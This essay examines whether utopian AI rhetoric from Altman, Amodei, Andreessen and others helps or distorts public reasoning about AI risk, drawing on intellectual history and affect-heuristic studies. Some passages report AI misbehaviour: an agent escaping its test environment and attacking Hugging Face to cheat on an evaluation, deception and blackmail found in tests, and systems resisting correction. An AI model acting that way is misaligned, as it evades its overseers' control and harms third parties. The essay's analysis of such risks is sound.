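# Does vivid utopian rhetoric help or distort public reasoning about AI risk?

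## What is utopian rhetoric about AI, and when does it help or distort reasoning?

Utopian rhetoric about artificial intelligence (AI) is public speech or writing that describes a greatly improved future to win support for a course of action. Heads of AI companies, investors and futurists often use it. They describe a future in which AI cures diseases, ends poverty and makes work optional, and they seek support ranging from investment to light regulation. Defenders think people cannot steer a technology without some idea of where they want it to go, while critics think the rhetoric distracts audiences from the dangers. The dispute is about public reasoning, meaning how citizens, journalists, funders and officials weigh evidence and options before a collective decision.

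In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. He recalled that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had set out to help scientists "cure or prevent all diseases this century". With advances in AI, he added, "we expect this will be possible much sooner". A reader can take that remark in three ways.

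A vision describes a possible and desired future without claiming how likely it is, so it isn't refuted if that future fails to arrive by a certain date. Taken as a vision, the remark is an invitation for people to imagine a world without disease and ask how much they want it.

A forecast is a claim that something will happen, with a stated or implied probability and date. Zuckerberg's "we expect" and "much sooner" sound like a loose forecast, but he gives no probability and no date beyond some time well before 2100. His claim is also weaker than it first sounds, because a cure can be possible for decades before most patients get it.

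A promise is a statement that a technology will deliver a benefit, made by someone who asks for money, time or permission. Zuckerberg's remark is one of six items that begin "Everyone will", which he introduces as ways Meta is building superintelligence. The disease goal comes from Biohub, the couple's research organisation. He also argues against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions, so he wants permission as well as customers. In *Mark Zuckerberg Pens Arguably Out of Touch and Self-Serving Manifesto*, Barmann (2026) read the whole essay as essentially an argument that Meta's AI would be better for humanity than its rivals'.

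### Why the difference matters

Someone judging a risk should treat visions, forecasts and promises differently. A vision gives no reason to revise any probability, though it may change what a person wants. A forecast can change probabilities if the forecaster has evidence or a good record, and it should often change them for dangers as well as benefits. AI that could end most disease within a few decades could probably also help somebody cause disease, so a reader who believes the hopeful date has reason to expect some of the dangers sooner too. To judge a promise, the reader needs to know what the speaker gains, what has to go right first, and whether anyone can hold the speaker to it. Promises also have effects before anyone can check them. The sociology of expectations studies these effects, including how statements about a technology's future shape money, careers and rules in the present.

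When one sentence can be all three, the speaker never has to choose. They can let investors take it as a forecast, then call it a vision when the date passes. Some leaders do make clear which they mean. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out OpenAI's hopes with the words "we envision" and soon afterwards wrote that "this outcome is not guaranteed", so readers know not to treat the picture as a prediction.

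Hype is promotion that raises expectations beyond what the evidence supports. The philosopher Adriana Placani's similar definition, which appears in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), is "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". In *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025) argue that hype is never accidental. They say companies craft it to overstate the good and play down the bad in order to attract attention, funding and clients, whereas scenarios and visions are meant to teach people something about the future. They may be right about a lot of companies. But outsiders can compare a claim with the evidence much more easily than they can establish a motive, so it is more practical to leave intent out of the definition and count exaggerated claims by honest enthusiasts as hype too.

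Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made. A firm that announces a cure after one small safety trial is hyping its drug, even if the drug later turns out to work. Calling a claim hype also does not make the opposite claim true. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis call artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) a fiction because people have repeatedly judged it out of reach for today's kind of language model. That judgment is itself a forecast, and it needs evidence as much as an executive's forecast does. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), hype differs from an ordinary mistake in creating an illusion of certainty about the future.

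### What AI risk covers

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, and the possible harms have little in common. Some are here already, such as fraud, job loss, surveillance and biased decisions. Others depend on stronger systems. Altman's list includes models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, growing cyber capabilities, and a future in which a handful of companies hold most of the power. The most extreme is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to "disempower and wipe out humanity". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's statement with one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is concerned with what AI does now to people with little power. The two organisations disagree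 about which harms deserve attention, so a message that reassures one may not address the other's worry. A convincing argument that there will still be jobs, for example, does not address the risk of a new pathogen.

The evidence also differs. Police can count fraud victims, but there are no past human extinctions to count, so estimates of existential risk have to rest on argument and on indirect signs, such as how AI systems behave in tests. Rhetoric can probably sway listeners more on existential risk, because they have fewer numbers to check it against.

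### A standard for helping and distorting

Rhetoric helps public reasoning if it makes beliefs about benefits more accurate, draws attention to relevant options, shows what is at stake and leaves people able to act. It distorts public reasoning if it changes a risk estimate for reasons unrelated to the risk, hides the conditions the benefits depend on or the people who would lose out, or makes one path look inevitable. The same speech can help in some of these ways and distort in others.

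Much utopian writing about AI is accurate, which counts in its favour. A person who believes that AI can do nothing for medicine is wrong, and a message that corrects this belief helps even when it comes from a company with a commercial interest. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) says he wrote about good outcomes partly because most people underestimate them.

The most interesting argument for utopias is that they can help people consider their options. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, argues that averting apocalypse is not enough: if AGI is going to transform society, people have to decide which transformations they want. Cave is a Cambridge academic, but the DeepMind Institute, part of Google's AI company, published the essay. One worry is that the most prominent utopias may crowd out other options. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing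 AI narratives*, interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020 and repeatedly heard that stories about AI run to extremes, presenting it as either a threat or a cure for everything. The scholars said there was a lack of modest stories about what people might want from AI in daily life, such as help with cleaning or care for the elderly. Chubb and colleagues are clear that they recorded what researchers believe about public stories. They did not survey the stories or the public.

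The part of the standard about risk estimates needs a more exact statement, and probability theory supplies one. A message should change someone's estimate of a harm only if that message is more likely in a world where the harm is coming than in a world where it is not, or less likely. The rule, in odds, is:

new odds of harm = old odds × (chance of the message if harm is coming ÷ chance of the message if it is not)

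Suppose a woman puts the chance of a serious AI disaster at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. She reads an AI company's moving account of a world without cancer. The account may make her feel better about AI, but the company would have published it whether or not a disaster was on the way, so her estimate should stay at 10 percent. She then learns that outside testers tried hard to get help with a pathogen from the company's model, and failed. That result may also reassure her, and if it is three times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, it should lower her odds of disaster to 1 to 27, or about 3.6 percent.

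An account of a world without cancer may reasonably change how much AI risk a reader would accept, but it usually isn't evidence that the risk is smaller. People easily confuse these two conclusions. One way they do so is through the affect heuristic, which means judging both the risks and the benefits of something by how good or bad it feels. Some benefits do reduce risk, though. Altman wants defences that would work against any pathogen, and someone with good evidence that such defences are coming should lower their estimate of the pathogen risk.

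It is easier to check whether a text states its conditions and identifies losers. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicts that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with them "(and good governance)" people could in theory have anything else. Most of the political questions concern that condition in brackets. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked who wins and who loses in the future described by each text they studied. They found very few losers in the manifesto of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, because it presents markets as "how we take care of people we don't know".

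An admission of risk does not by itself show whether utopian rhetoric helps or distorts reasoning. Barkett (2026) proposes a good test in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, which is whether the admission narrows the claims that follow or introduces a real alternative. If the rest of the text would read the same without it, the admission has only made the author look reasonable. Barkett applies the test to essays by two company leaders and finds that their admissions fall short, but notes that this kind of close reading cannot show how audiences respond. Checking a text for missing conditions has the same limit. Anyone can do it, but finding out whether the text changed people's estimates takes a study of readers.

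Treating AI development as inevitable distorts reasoning by ruling out options before anyone has weighed them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often spoke as if nobody could avoid the development of AI. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". The paper interprets his view as a product of belief in inevitability, but a transcript can't prove that, and he may simply have been making a sound forecast about Congress. Still, a pause would need senators' votes, so his forecast was partly about his own choices.

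### Two invented messages

The two statements below are made up, and both begin with an image that is easy to picture. A health minister makes the first.

> Maya is four, and her disease is so rare that no company is looking for a treatment. AI could make the search cheap enough to try. Hospitals would have to share records, and the drug regulator would have to hire people who can check the results, but so far we have paid for neither. Some laboratory staff would lose their jobs. The same software could help a poisoner, so we may decide to license it slowly. Parliament votes in May, and you can tell your member which version you want.

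The other speaker is an investor.

> Picture the last cancer ward closing its doors. AI will get us there within ten years, and nothing can stop it now. People panicked about electricity too. The only choice left is whether our country gets there first.

The minister's message passes. It contains a benefit, two unmet conditions, a group that would lose out, a danger and a choice about speed, and it gives the listener something to do before May. It doesn't suggest that the poisoner is less likely because Maya is ill. But "could" is compatible with a chance of 5 percent or 80 percent, and a careful listener would ask which.

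The investor's message fails on nearly every count, although, unlike the minister's, it gives a date that people can check. The line about electricity is meant to lower the listener's estimate of the danger. It might carry a little weight if the investor had counted past warnings about new technologies and reported how many came true. As it stands, it only makes worried people look silly. By saying "nothing can stop it" and "the only choice left", the investor rules out slower development without arguing against it. The cancer ward puts the burden on critics by making them seem to favour cancer. Barkett calls this type of move the humanitarian pivot, in which the speaker presents the continued suffering of the most vulnerable as the consequence of holding back.

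The same standard applies to frightening rhetoric. If the investor had described a mass grave instead of a closing ward and still said "nothing can stop it now", the message would be just as bad. The image would give no evidence about how likely the deaths are, and the fatalism would leave people with nothing to do. But a frightening message can also meet the standard. If a speaker gives a sound explanation of why systems with certain goals would resist correction, listeners who raise their estimate of the risk are reasoning well, even if they find it unpleasant.

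Oldenburg and Papyshev, who studied a single text for each camp, conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy each prefers. But they give too little weight to "unless", because a prediction that something will happen unless people act leaves readers a choice. MIRI's warning is of this kind, since it calls for a global off switch. Their criticism that the warning offers one drastic remedy and leaves little room for others is stronger, and it would apply equally to a utopia that did the same.

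## Where do today's AI utopias come from, and what do they promise?

Much of what AI executives promise is older than their companies. In 1988 the philosopher Max More and the legal scholar Tom Bell started a magazine, *Extropy*, and a small, mostly Californian movement grew up around it. The Extropians wanted technology to end ageing, enlarge the mind and carry people into space. Their principles included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", meaning something close to free markets. They were the most exuberant wing of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to develop that view in a more academic way.

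O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of a technological "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann. A colleague recalled in 1958 that von Neumann expected machines to improve their own design until they far surpassed people. Irving John Good refined the idea in the 1960s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of people and computers around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot points out that upheaval comes before paradise in such stories, a pattern familiar from religion.

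People as well as ideas connect this history to the AI companies. In 2006 Kurzweil, the investor Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute, a small research group, started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. At the 2010 meeting Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding the AI company DeepMind, met Thiel, and he became one of its first big investors. Kurzweil joined Google in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

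Novels supplied much of the imagery of today's AI utopias. Iain M. Banks's Culture series is about a far-future society with no money and no need to work, where vastly superior machines look after everyone. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects tributes to the series from tech executives. Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of Banks's kind, and Hassabis has described the series as "the best picture of a post-AGI future". Boucher and McAvan think the novels give executives a handy vocabulary for benevolent rule by machines that leaves out politics. They do not claim that the books caused anything, and this caution is sensible because Banks was a socialist and most people who read his novels do not go into AI.

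### How the worry grew out of the hope

Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' mailing list as a teenager. In an early essay he raged that 150,000 people die every day, and he looked to superintelligence to stop the deaths. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, to bring about superintelligence sooner.

Yudkowsky at first assumed that a mind much cleverer than ours would also work out what is right and do it, so he did not see safety as a separate problem. In a series of blog essays in 2008 he described how he lost that belief. He had begun to plan for the case, which he thought unlikely, that there was no objective morality for the machine to discover. That meant deciding what the machine should want instead, and over the next few years this backup plan became his main one. He came to think of an AI as a process that steers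 the world towards whatever its goals specify, and he saw nothing in intelligence itself that would make those goals good. Bostrom later called this the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. By the mid-2000s the institute was working mainly on the dangers of AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which now calls for a global off switch.

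One of the best-known warnings about AI comes from Yudkowsky, a utopian who dropped one premise and kept most of the others. According to the magazine Arc, he puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent, and he and his co-author Nate Soares want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. Yet both think a benevolent superintelligence may be feasible one day. Bostrom has also combined hope with fear since *Astronomical Waste* (2003), his paper on what is lost by delaying technological progress, which nevertheless ranks safety above speed.

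The warnings also drew people into AI development. O'Sullivan notes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became required reading in Silicon Valley, and that Musk recommended it, saying AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A year later Musk helped found OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, since he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind find funding and mattered to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite, which suggests that vivid warnings can speed up the technology they are meant to slow.

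### What the main texts promise

Four essays and a manifesto contain most of the promises that people now argue about. Andreessen (2023) predicted material abundance from markets and machines in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Altman (2024) predicted prosperity on a scale that would once have looked like magic in *The Intelligence Age*, and he returned to the theme in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* between Altman's two essays. In January 2026 he published a darker sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he described as an attempt to confront the dangers on the way to the better world of his first essay.

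Musk and Hassabis have mostly made their promises in interviews and at public events. Hassabis told the US programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within a decade or so, and he uses the phrase "radical abundance" for the world that could follow. Musk told a US–Saudi investment forum in November 2025 that work would be optional in ten to twenty years and that money would eventually stop mattering. He recommended the Culture novels to anyone who wanted to picture such a future.

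| Speaker | Benefits | Dates | How AI brings them | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Goods as cheap as pencils; 50 billion people or more | None | Markets and technology multiply intelligence and energy | Free markets; nobody slows AI |
| Altman, 2024 | Shared prosperity, a repaired climate, a space colony | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Deep learning at ever larger scale | Enough chips, energy and data centres |
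| Amodei, 2024 | Most diseases beaten, lifespans of 150, fast growth in poor countries | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI", which could come as early as 2026 | Millions of AI copies do research | Safe AI, democracies in the lead, political effort |
| Altman, 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | Useful robots perhaps in 2027; abundance in the 2030s | AI speeds up AI research; robots build robots | Solve alignment, then spread access |
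| Hassabis, 2025 | An end to disease; "radical abundance" | Perhaps a decade for disease | Faster science | Safe development; fair distribution |
| Musk, 2025 | Optional work; money irrelevant | 10 to 20 years for work | AI and humanoid robots | Enough electricity and raw materials |
| Amodei, 2026 | The same better world, after a dangerous passage | Powerful AI perhaps in 1 to 2 years | AI helps build its successor | Company safeguards and narrow laws |

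Altman's timeline is imprecise. Two thousand days from his September 2024 essay ends in early 2030, and five thousand ends in 2038. He also claimed only that superintelligence is "possible" by then, as quoted in Morris (2024), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. In July 2026 he went further and said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity, and Musk agreed on X. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Kurzweil expected an unmistakable break, whereas Altman expects a gradual change during which daily life still seems normal, so almost any new capability can count as a sign. That makes Altman's claim very hard to refute. Amodei gave people a clearer definition to use when arguing about whether powerful AI exists yet: a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies.

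Amodei is also the only one of the group who explains in detail how intelligence would turn into cures. He argues that even a superior mind could not solve everything at once, because cells grow at their own speed, data are often missing, some systems are chaotic and human trials take time. He claims that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold. Five to ten years at that rate would bring 50 to 100 years of progress, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

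Amodei's argument depends on the tenfold figure. His evidence is that the same few scientists make major discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This evidence is reasonable but not strong. Famous scientists get better laboratories and more money, so their repeated success partly reflects their resources. A list of discoveries that could have come sooner also leaves out the ideas that looked just as good and failed.

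Some of Amodei's numbers go beyond what his reasoning supports. He observes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year, and he thinks reductions of 95 percent or more are possible. But a 2 percent annual decline over 50 to 100 years cuts deaths by 64 to 87 percent, and reaching 95 percent would take nearly 150 years. So AI would have to do more than compress a century of the present trend. Amodei does warn that his list rests on no rigorous method and will be wrong in its details.

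### Who gains, and what could go wrong

Andreessen says everyone gains. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, with the rest going to society, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. But the ratio doesn't show how the other 98 percent is divided between, for example, the customer who gets a cheap translation and the translator who loses a living. It also describes a past in which new machines still needed plenty of workers. Andreessen is sure this will continue. He expects technology to keep raising wages, and he thinks a universal basic income would turn people into zoo animals.

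Altman treats distribution mainly as a matter of supply. Without enough infrastructure, he warned in 2024, AI would become something that wars get fought over and "mostly a tool for rich people". Fast Company Middle East objected that AI seemed more likely to concentrate intelligence among those who already had the resources to use it. Altman has a point, since scarce computing power would go to the highest bidder. But his company also needs investors to pay for the infrastructure he recommends, so his promises are also requests for money. In a 2025 post, which TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s vision for AI is huge* quotes, he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might cure cancer or tutor every student on earth. If there were only enough for one of these, he added, "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". By March 2026 he was less cheerful. Fortune (2026) reported that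 he expected the next few years to be "a painful adjustment", with intense debates over how to reshape society.

Amodei gives the most attention to people who might lose out. He says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched rich countries and did little for poor ones, and he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20 percent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The region would therefore come close to China's roughly $13,000 only at the end of that period, and population growth would delay it further. Amodei admits that he has no clear answer about work. He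 thinks that today's economy will stop making sense in the long run, and that a basic income would be only a small part of whatever replaces it.

The texts differ more sharply on the dangers. Andreessen hardly acknowledges any. In an essay from June 2023, quoted by Shin (2023), he wrote that AI "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". The manifesto adds that humans will always be the masters of technology, and, as Vice reported, it lists risk management and tech ethics among the enemies of progress. The toaster argument misses what people fear, because an AI system does not have to be alive to do harm. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that the models were only trying to finish a task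 that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. He meant this as a reason for calm about the singularity, and he is right on that point, but the attack is also an example of a machine doing damage with no wishes of its own.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman says that a small misalignment, multiplied by hundreds of millions of users, can do a great deal of harm, and he makes solving alignment (getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term) the first step on his preferred path. He gives no reason to expect this step to succeed, and the AI companies are not waiting for it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for the essay but complained that it tries to persuade readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. Altman's admission fails Barkett's test of whether an admission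 changes the claims around it, because his forecasts for the 2030s would be the same without the sentences on safety.

*The Adolescence of Technology* focuses on the risks. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in one country around 2027. He then lists what a national security adviser should fear: that this country has hostile aims, that terrorists hire its people, that a dictator controls it, that it wrecks the job market, or that it changes the world too fast for anyone to cope. He worries because developers cannot reliably predict how their models will behave, and tests have already turned up deception and blackmail. This is a weaker and more plausible claim than the view, which he does not accept, that training must produce machines that seek power. He still thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully".

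### Does Amodei escape his own objections?

Before 2024 Amodei mostly avoided writing about the benefits of AI, and he gave four reasons. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did, so talking about risks had more effect. He also thought that company leaders who praise their own technology sound like propagandists, and that too many people in AI talk like prophets leading their followers to salvation. Finally, he thought a science-fiction tone puts most readers off and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

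Amodei only partly avoids propaganda. He shows his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it, which propagandists usually don't do. His confidence also varies believably by subject. It is highest for biology and lower for economic growth, and he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace. But his proposal for peace is that a coalition of democracies should scale up AI quickly and keep the best chips from its rivals. Whatever its merits, that policy would help an American AI company such as his own. He also published his vivid account of the benefits in October 2024, fifteen months before the companion piece on the dangers, which is 38 pages long according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In between, someone who knew Amodei only from his long essays would have seen only the optimistic half of his view.

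He does worse at avoiding grandiosity. The essay closes by predicting that many people will be "literally moved to tears" and by calling its vision "a thing of transcendent beauty". This language is religious, although he avoids presenting himself as a prophet by claiming only "some small role" in the vision for himself and his readers.

"Machines of Loving Grace" takes its title from a Richard Brautigan poem about benevolent machines and turns to a Culture novel in its last pages. Amodei admits in a footnote that this breaks his own rule about avoiding science-fiction baggage. More interestingly, the essay includes lifespans of 150, the prospect of living as long as one wants, and full control over one's body and moods, all of which the Extropians were asking for in the 1990s. It leaves out mind uploading, which Amodei considers almost certainly possible but too far off. He writes in a biologist's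 tone rather than the Extropians', which is an improvement because it lets doctors and economists argue with him, but it also makes a contested idea of the good life look like ordinary medical progress. He concedes that not everyone will share the essay's values, but soon afterwards suggests that attempts to imagine a good world all lead to roughly the same place.

### Do utopia and doom share an assumption?

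Critics of both camps think they share an assumption. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reports that optimists and those who want a pause both believe AI is vastly powerful and will decide civilisation's fate, while a third group, many of them academics, dismisses both views as hype. O'Sullivan develops the criticism most fully. He argues that predicting superintelligence in five to twenty years places it close enough to justify huge investment now and far enough away to put off accountability. He also argues that people who believe superintelligence is coming anyway stop asking whether anyone should build it, and that if it could kill everyone, decisions seem to belong to the few who understand it, who are also the people building it. His main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Microsoft and the staff got him reinstated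 within days. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) reaches a similar view by examining public statements from influential technology commentators, and finds that the assumptions about time in these statements reduce the room for democratic intervention.

The critics are right that both camps assume AI will be enormously powerful, but the charge that both treat it as inevitable fits company leaders such as Amodei and Altman much better than it fits Andreessen or Yudkowsky and Soares. *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, by Noah Smith of the blog Noahpinion, separates the belief that progress will happen from the belief that it will do good. Amodei and Andreessen differ on both. Amodei thinks the basic technology is more or less inevitable and the outcome open. Andreessen thinks the outcome is good but that governments could easily stop the technology,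 as he believes they stopped nuclear power, which is why he is so angry. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want assumes that people still have a choice, as does MIRI's off switch.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the stories told by existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critics of present harms. They ask what future each group wants, what it thinks is wrong with society now, how it regards science, and how much power it thinks people have to manage the risks. They conclude that all three stories could narrow the options policymakers consider, and they would prefer pragmatic regulation. Including the third group is important because it shows that critics of hype have a story about the future too. But their study is a close reading, like Barkett's, so it can't show that any official actually considered fewer options.

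One reply to O'Sullivan is that a claim can be both convenient for the speaker and true. Drug companies profit from saying that their drugs work, and some of those drugs do work. The history supports this reply, because Good wrote about self-improving machines half a century before OpenAI existed, and Yudkowsky turned to the dangers when there was hardly any money in them. The most alarmed people are also asking for a ban that would ruin the companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some people called even the embarrassing Hugging Face breach a marketing stunt. If both good and bad news about AI count as promotion, no event could count against the critics' theory.

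A speaker's word does deserve less weight when the claim is convenient for the speaker. An executive would probably announce that superintelligence is close whether or not it was true, just as the company would probably describe a world without cancer either way. Listeners should instead look at tests, published results and arguments that would be just as good coming from someone else. O'Sullivan is also right that past forecasters repeatedly promised human-level AI in a couple of decades and were wrong. That record is a good reason to distrust such forecasts, but not to ignore what present systems can do.

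His strongest point holds despite all of this because, he says, it does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He wants workers, local communities and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over how AI enters their lives. If Amodei is right that something like a country of geniuses is a few years away, it would not follow that the companies should decide when to switch it on. The case for giving the public a say would be stronger, because the decision would have much larger consequences.

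## Does hearing about benefits make people judge the risks smaller?

Hearing about benefits usually lowers people's judgments of risk by a modest amount, but most of the evidence concerns technologies older than AI. Psychologists came to the question after noticing that when people rate activities for both risk and benefit, the two scores tend to move in opposite directions. People see smoking and food additives as dangerous and not much use, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern under two different ways of measuring it. People who liked an activity overall scored its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

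This is odd because risks and benefits are separate facts. The benefit of driving to work is getting there, and the risk is a crash. Knowing how big one is tells you little about the other.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed an explanation they called the affect heuristic. Over a lifetime, people come to associate good and bad feelings with their mental images of things. Properly judging the risk of nuclear power would mean recalling accidents, estimating how often they happen and weighing them up, but the feeling comes immediately, so people base their judgment on it. They use the same feeling to judge benefit. News that improves the feeling should therefore change both judgments, even if it concerns only one of them.

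### The experiments

If people rely on feelings to save effort, hurrying them should strengthen the tendency to judge more beneficial things as less risky. Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and gave about half of them roughly five seconds per rating. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk and benefit ratings moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relation. Across the items, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.80 in the hurried group and −0.75 in the other. Within each student's own answers, the mean correlation was −0.45 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small and the within-student difference is only borderline significant, so this experiment is weak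 support by itself.

The second experiment is the important one because it changed what people knew. The researchers asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. Depending on the student's group, the texts argued that the risks were high, the risks were low, the benefits were high or the benefits were low. Each text kept to its subject, so the one on the benefits of nuclear power covered imported oil, unlimited supply and economic growth but left out accidents.

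Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as the researchers intended. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, students' ratings of the one the text didn't mention (risk or benefit) moved in the predicted direction.

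Individual answers were much less consistent. A text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45 percent of cases, didn't change in 31 percent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 percent. The heuristic is therefore a tendency across a group, and many readers don't show it on a given occasion.

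More than twenty years later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in Britain. They registered their plans in advance and used a better statistical method.

| Text people read | Rating the text left out | Average change in that rating (ten-point scale) |
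|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

Three of the four texts had the predicted effect. The high-benefit text, which most resembles a utopian essay, lowered risk ratings by about six-tenths of a point. That is a real effect for a single paragraph, but too small to make a frightened person calm. It may also be a slight overestimate, because neither experiment included a group that read nothing, so some of the change might come from asking people the same question twice.

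The high-risk text produced the biggest change in the table, lowering benefit ratings by a full point. If utopian writing leads people to underestimate the dangers of AI, frightening writing probably leads them to underestimate the benefits at least as much.

Efendic and colleagues also tried a version in which people read about risks and benefits together, but they dropped it from the analysis because they could not use it to test the inverse relation. Results from that version would have been relevant here, since some of the texts people argue about, such as Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, discuss both.

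The researchers note that they did not show feelings to be the cause. People may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and so answer the same question twice. Or they may work out whether the technology is worth having on balance and give that answer on both scales, which requires no feeling. The two experiments can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for anyone who wants to fix the problem, because confusion over words should shrink if researchers ask for the chance of a specific harm, while a gut feeling might affect that answer too.

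### Why averages exaggerate the link

In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) analysed how 575 Swedish adults, aged 19 to 35, rated 64 activities ranging from taking cocaine to drinking water. One group of 187 rated both the risk and the benefit of each activity. Activities with higher average benefit ratings tended to have lower average risk ratings, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation was −0.86 when the researchers compared average risk ratings from another 195 people with average benefit ratings from 193 others.

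People's views of benefit only partly predict their views of risk. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each person who had rated both, the mean was −0.50, and the correlations varied widely between people.

Both figures can describe the same people. Suppose each activity has a risk score and a benefit score that Swedes roughly share, and these shared scores correlate at −0.85. Each person's ratings then add deviations of their own, from taste, experience or carelessness. If the deviations are unrelated to one another and their variance is 0.7 times that of the shared scores, the correlation inside one person's answers will be about

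−0.85 ÷ (1 + 0.7) = −0.50

Averaging over 190 people almost cancels out the deviations. Their variance falls to 0.7 ÷ 190, or about 0.004, and the correlation returns to −0.85. The average describes what Swedes collectively think of cocaine and water, but it does not describe well how closely any one person links risk to benefit.

Skagerlund and colleagues take the close match between the two correlations, −0.85 and −0.86, as a sign that feelings shape each judgment even when people rate only risk or only benefit. The match does show that the pattern doesn't come from comparing two scales side by side. But the pattern could also arise because some things really are dangerous and have little benefit. In a follow-up with 41 students, cocaine scored 6.22 out of 7 for risk and 1.59 for benefit, while reading scored 1.42 and 6.10. Raters with no feelings about the items would probably still produce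 a negative correlation from a list like that.

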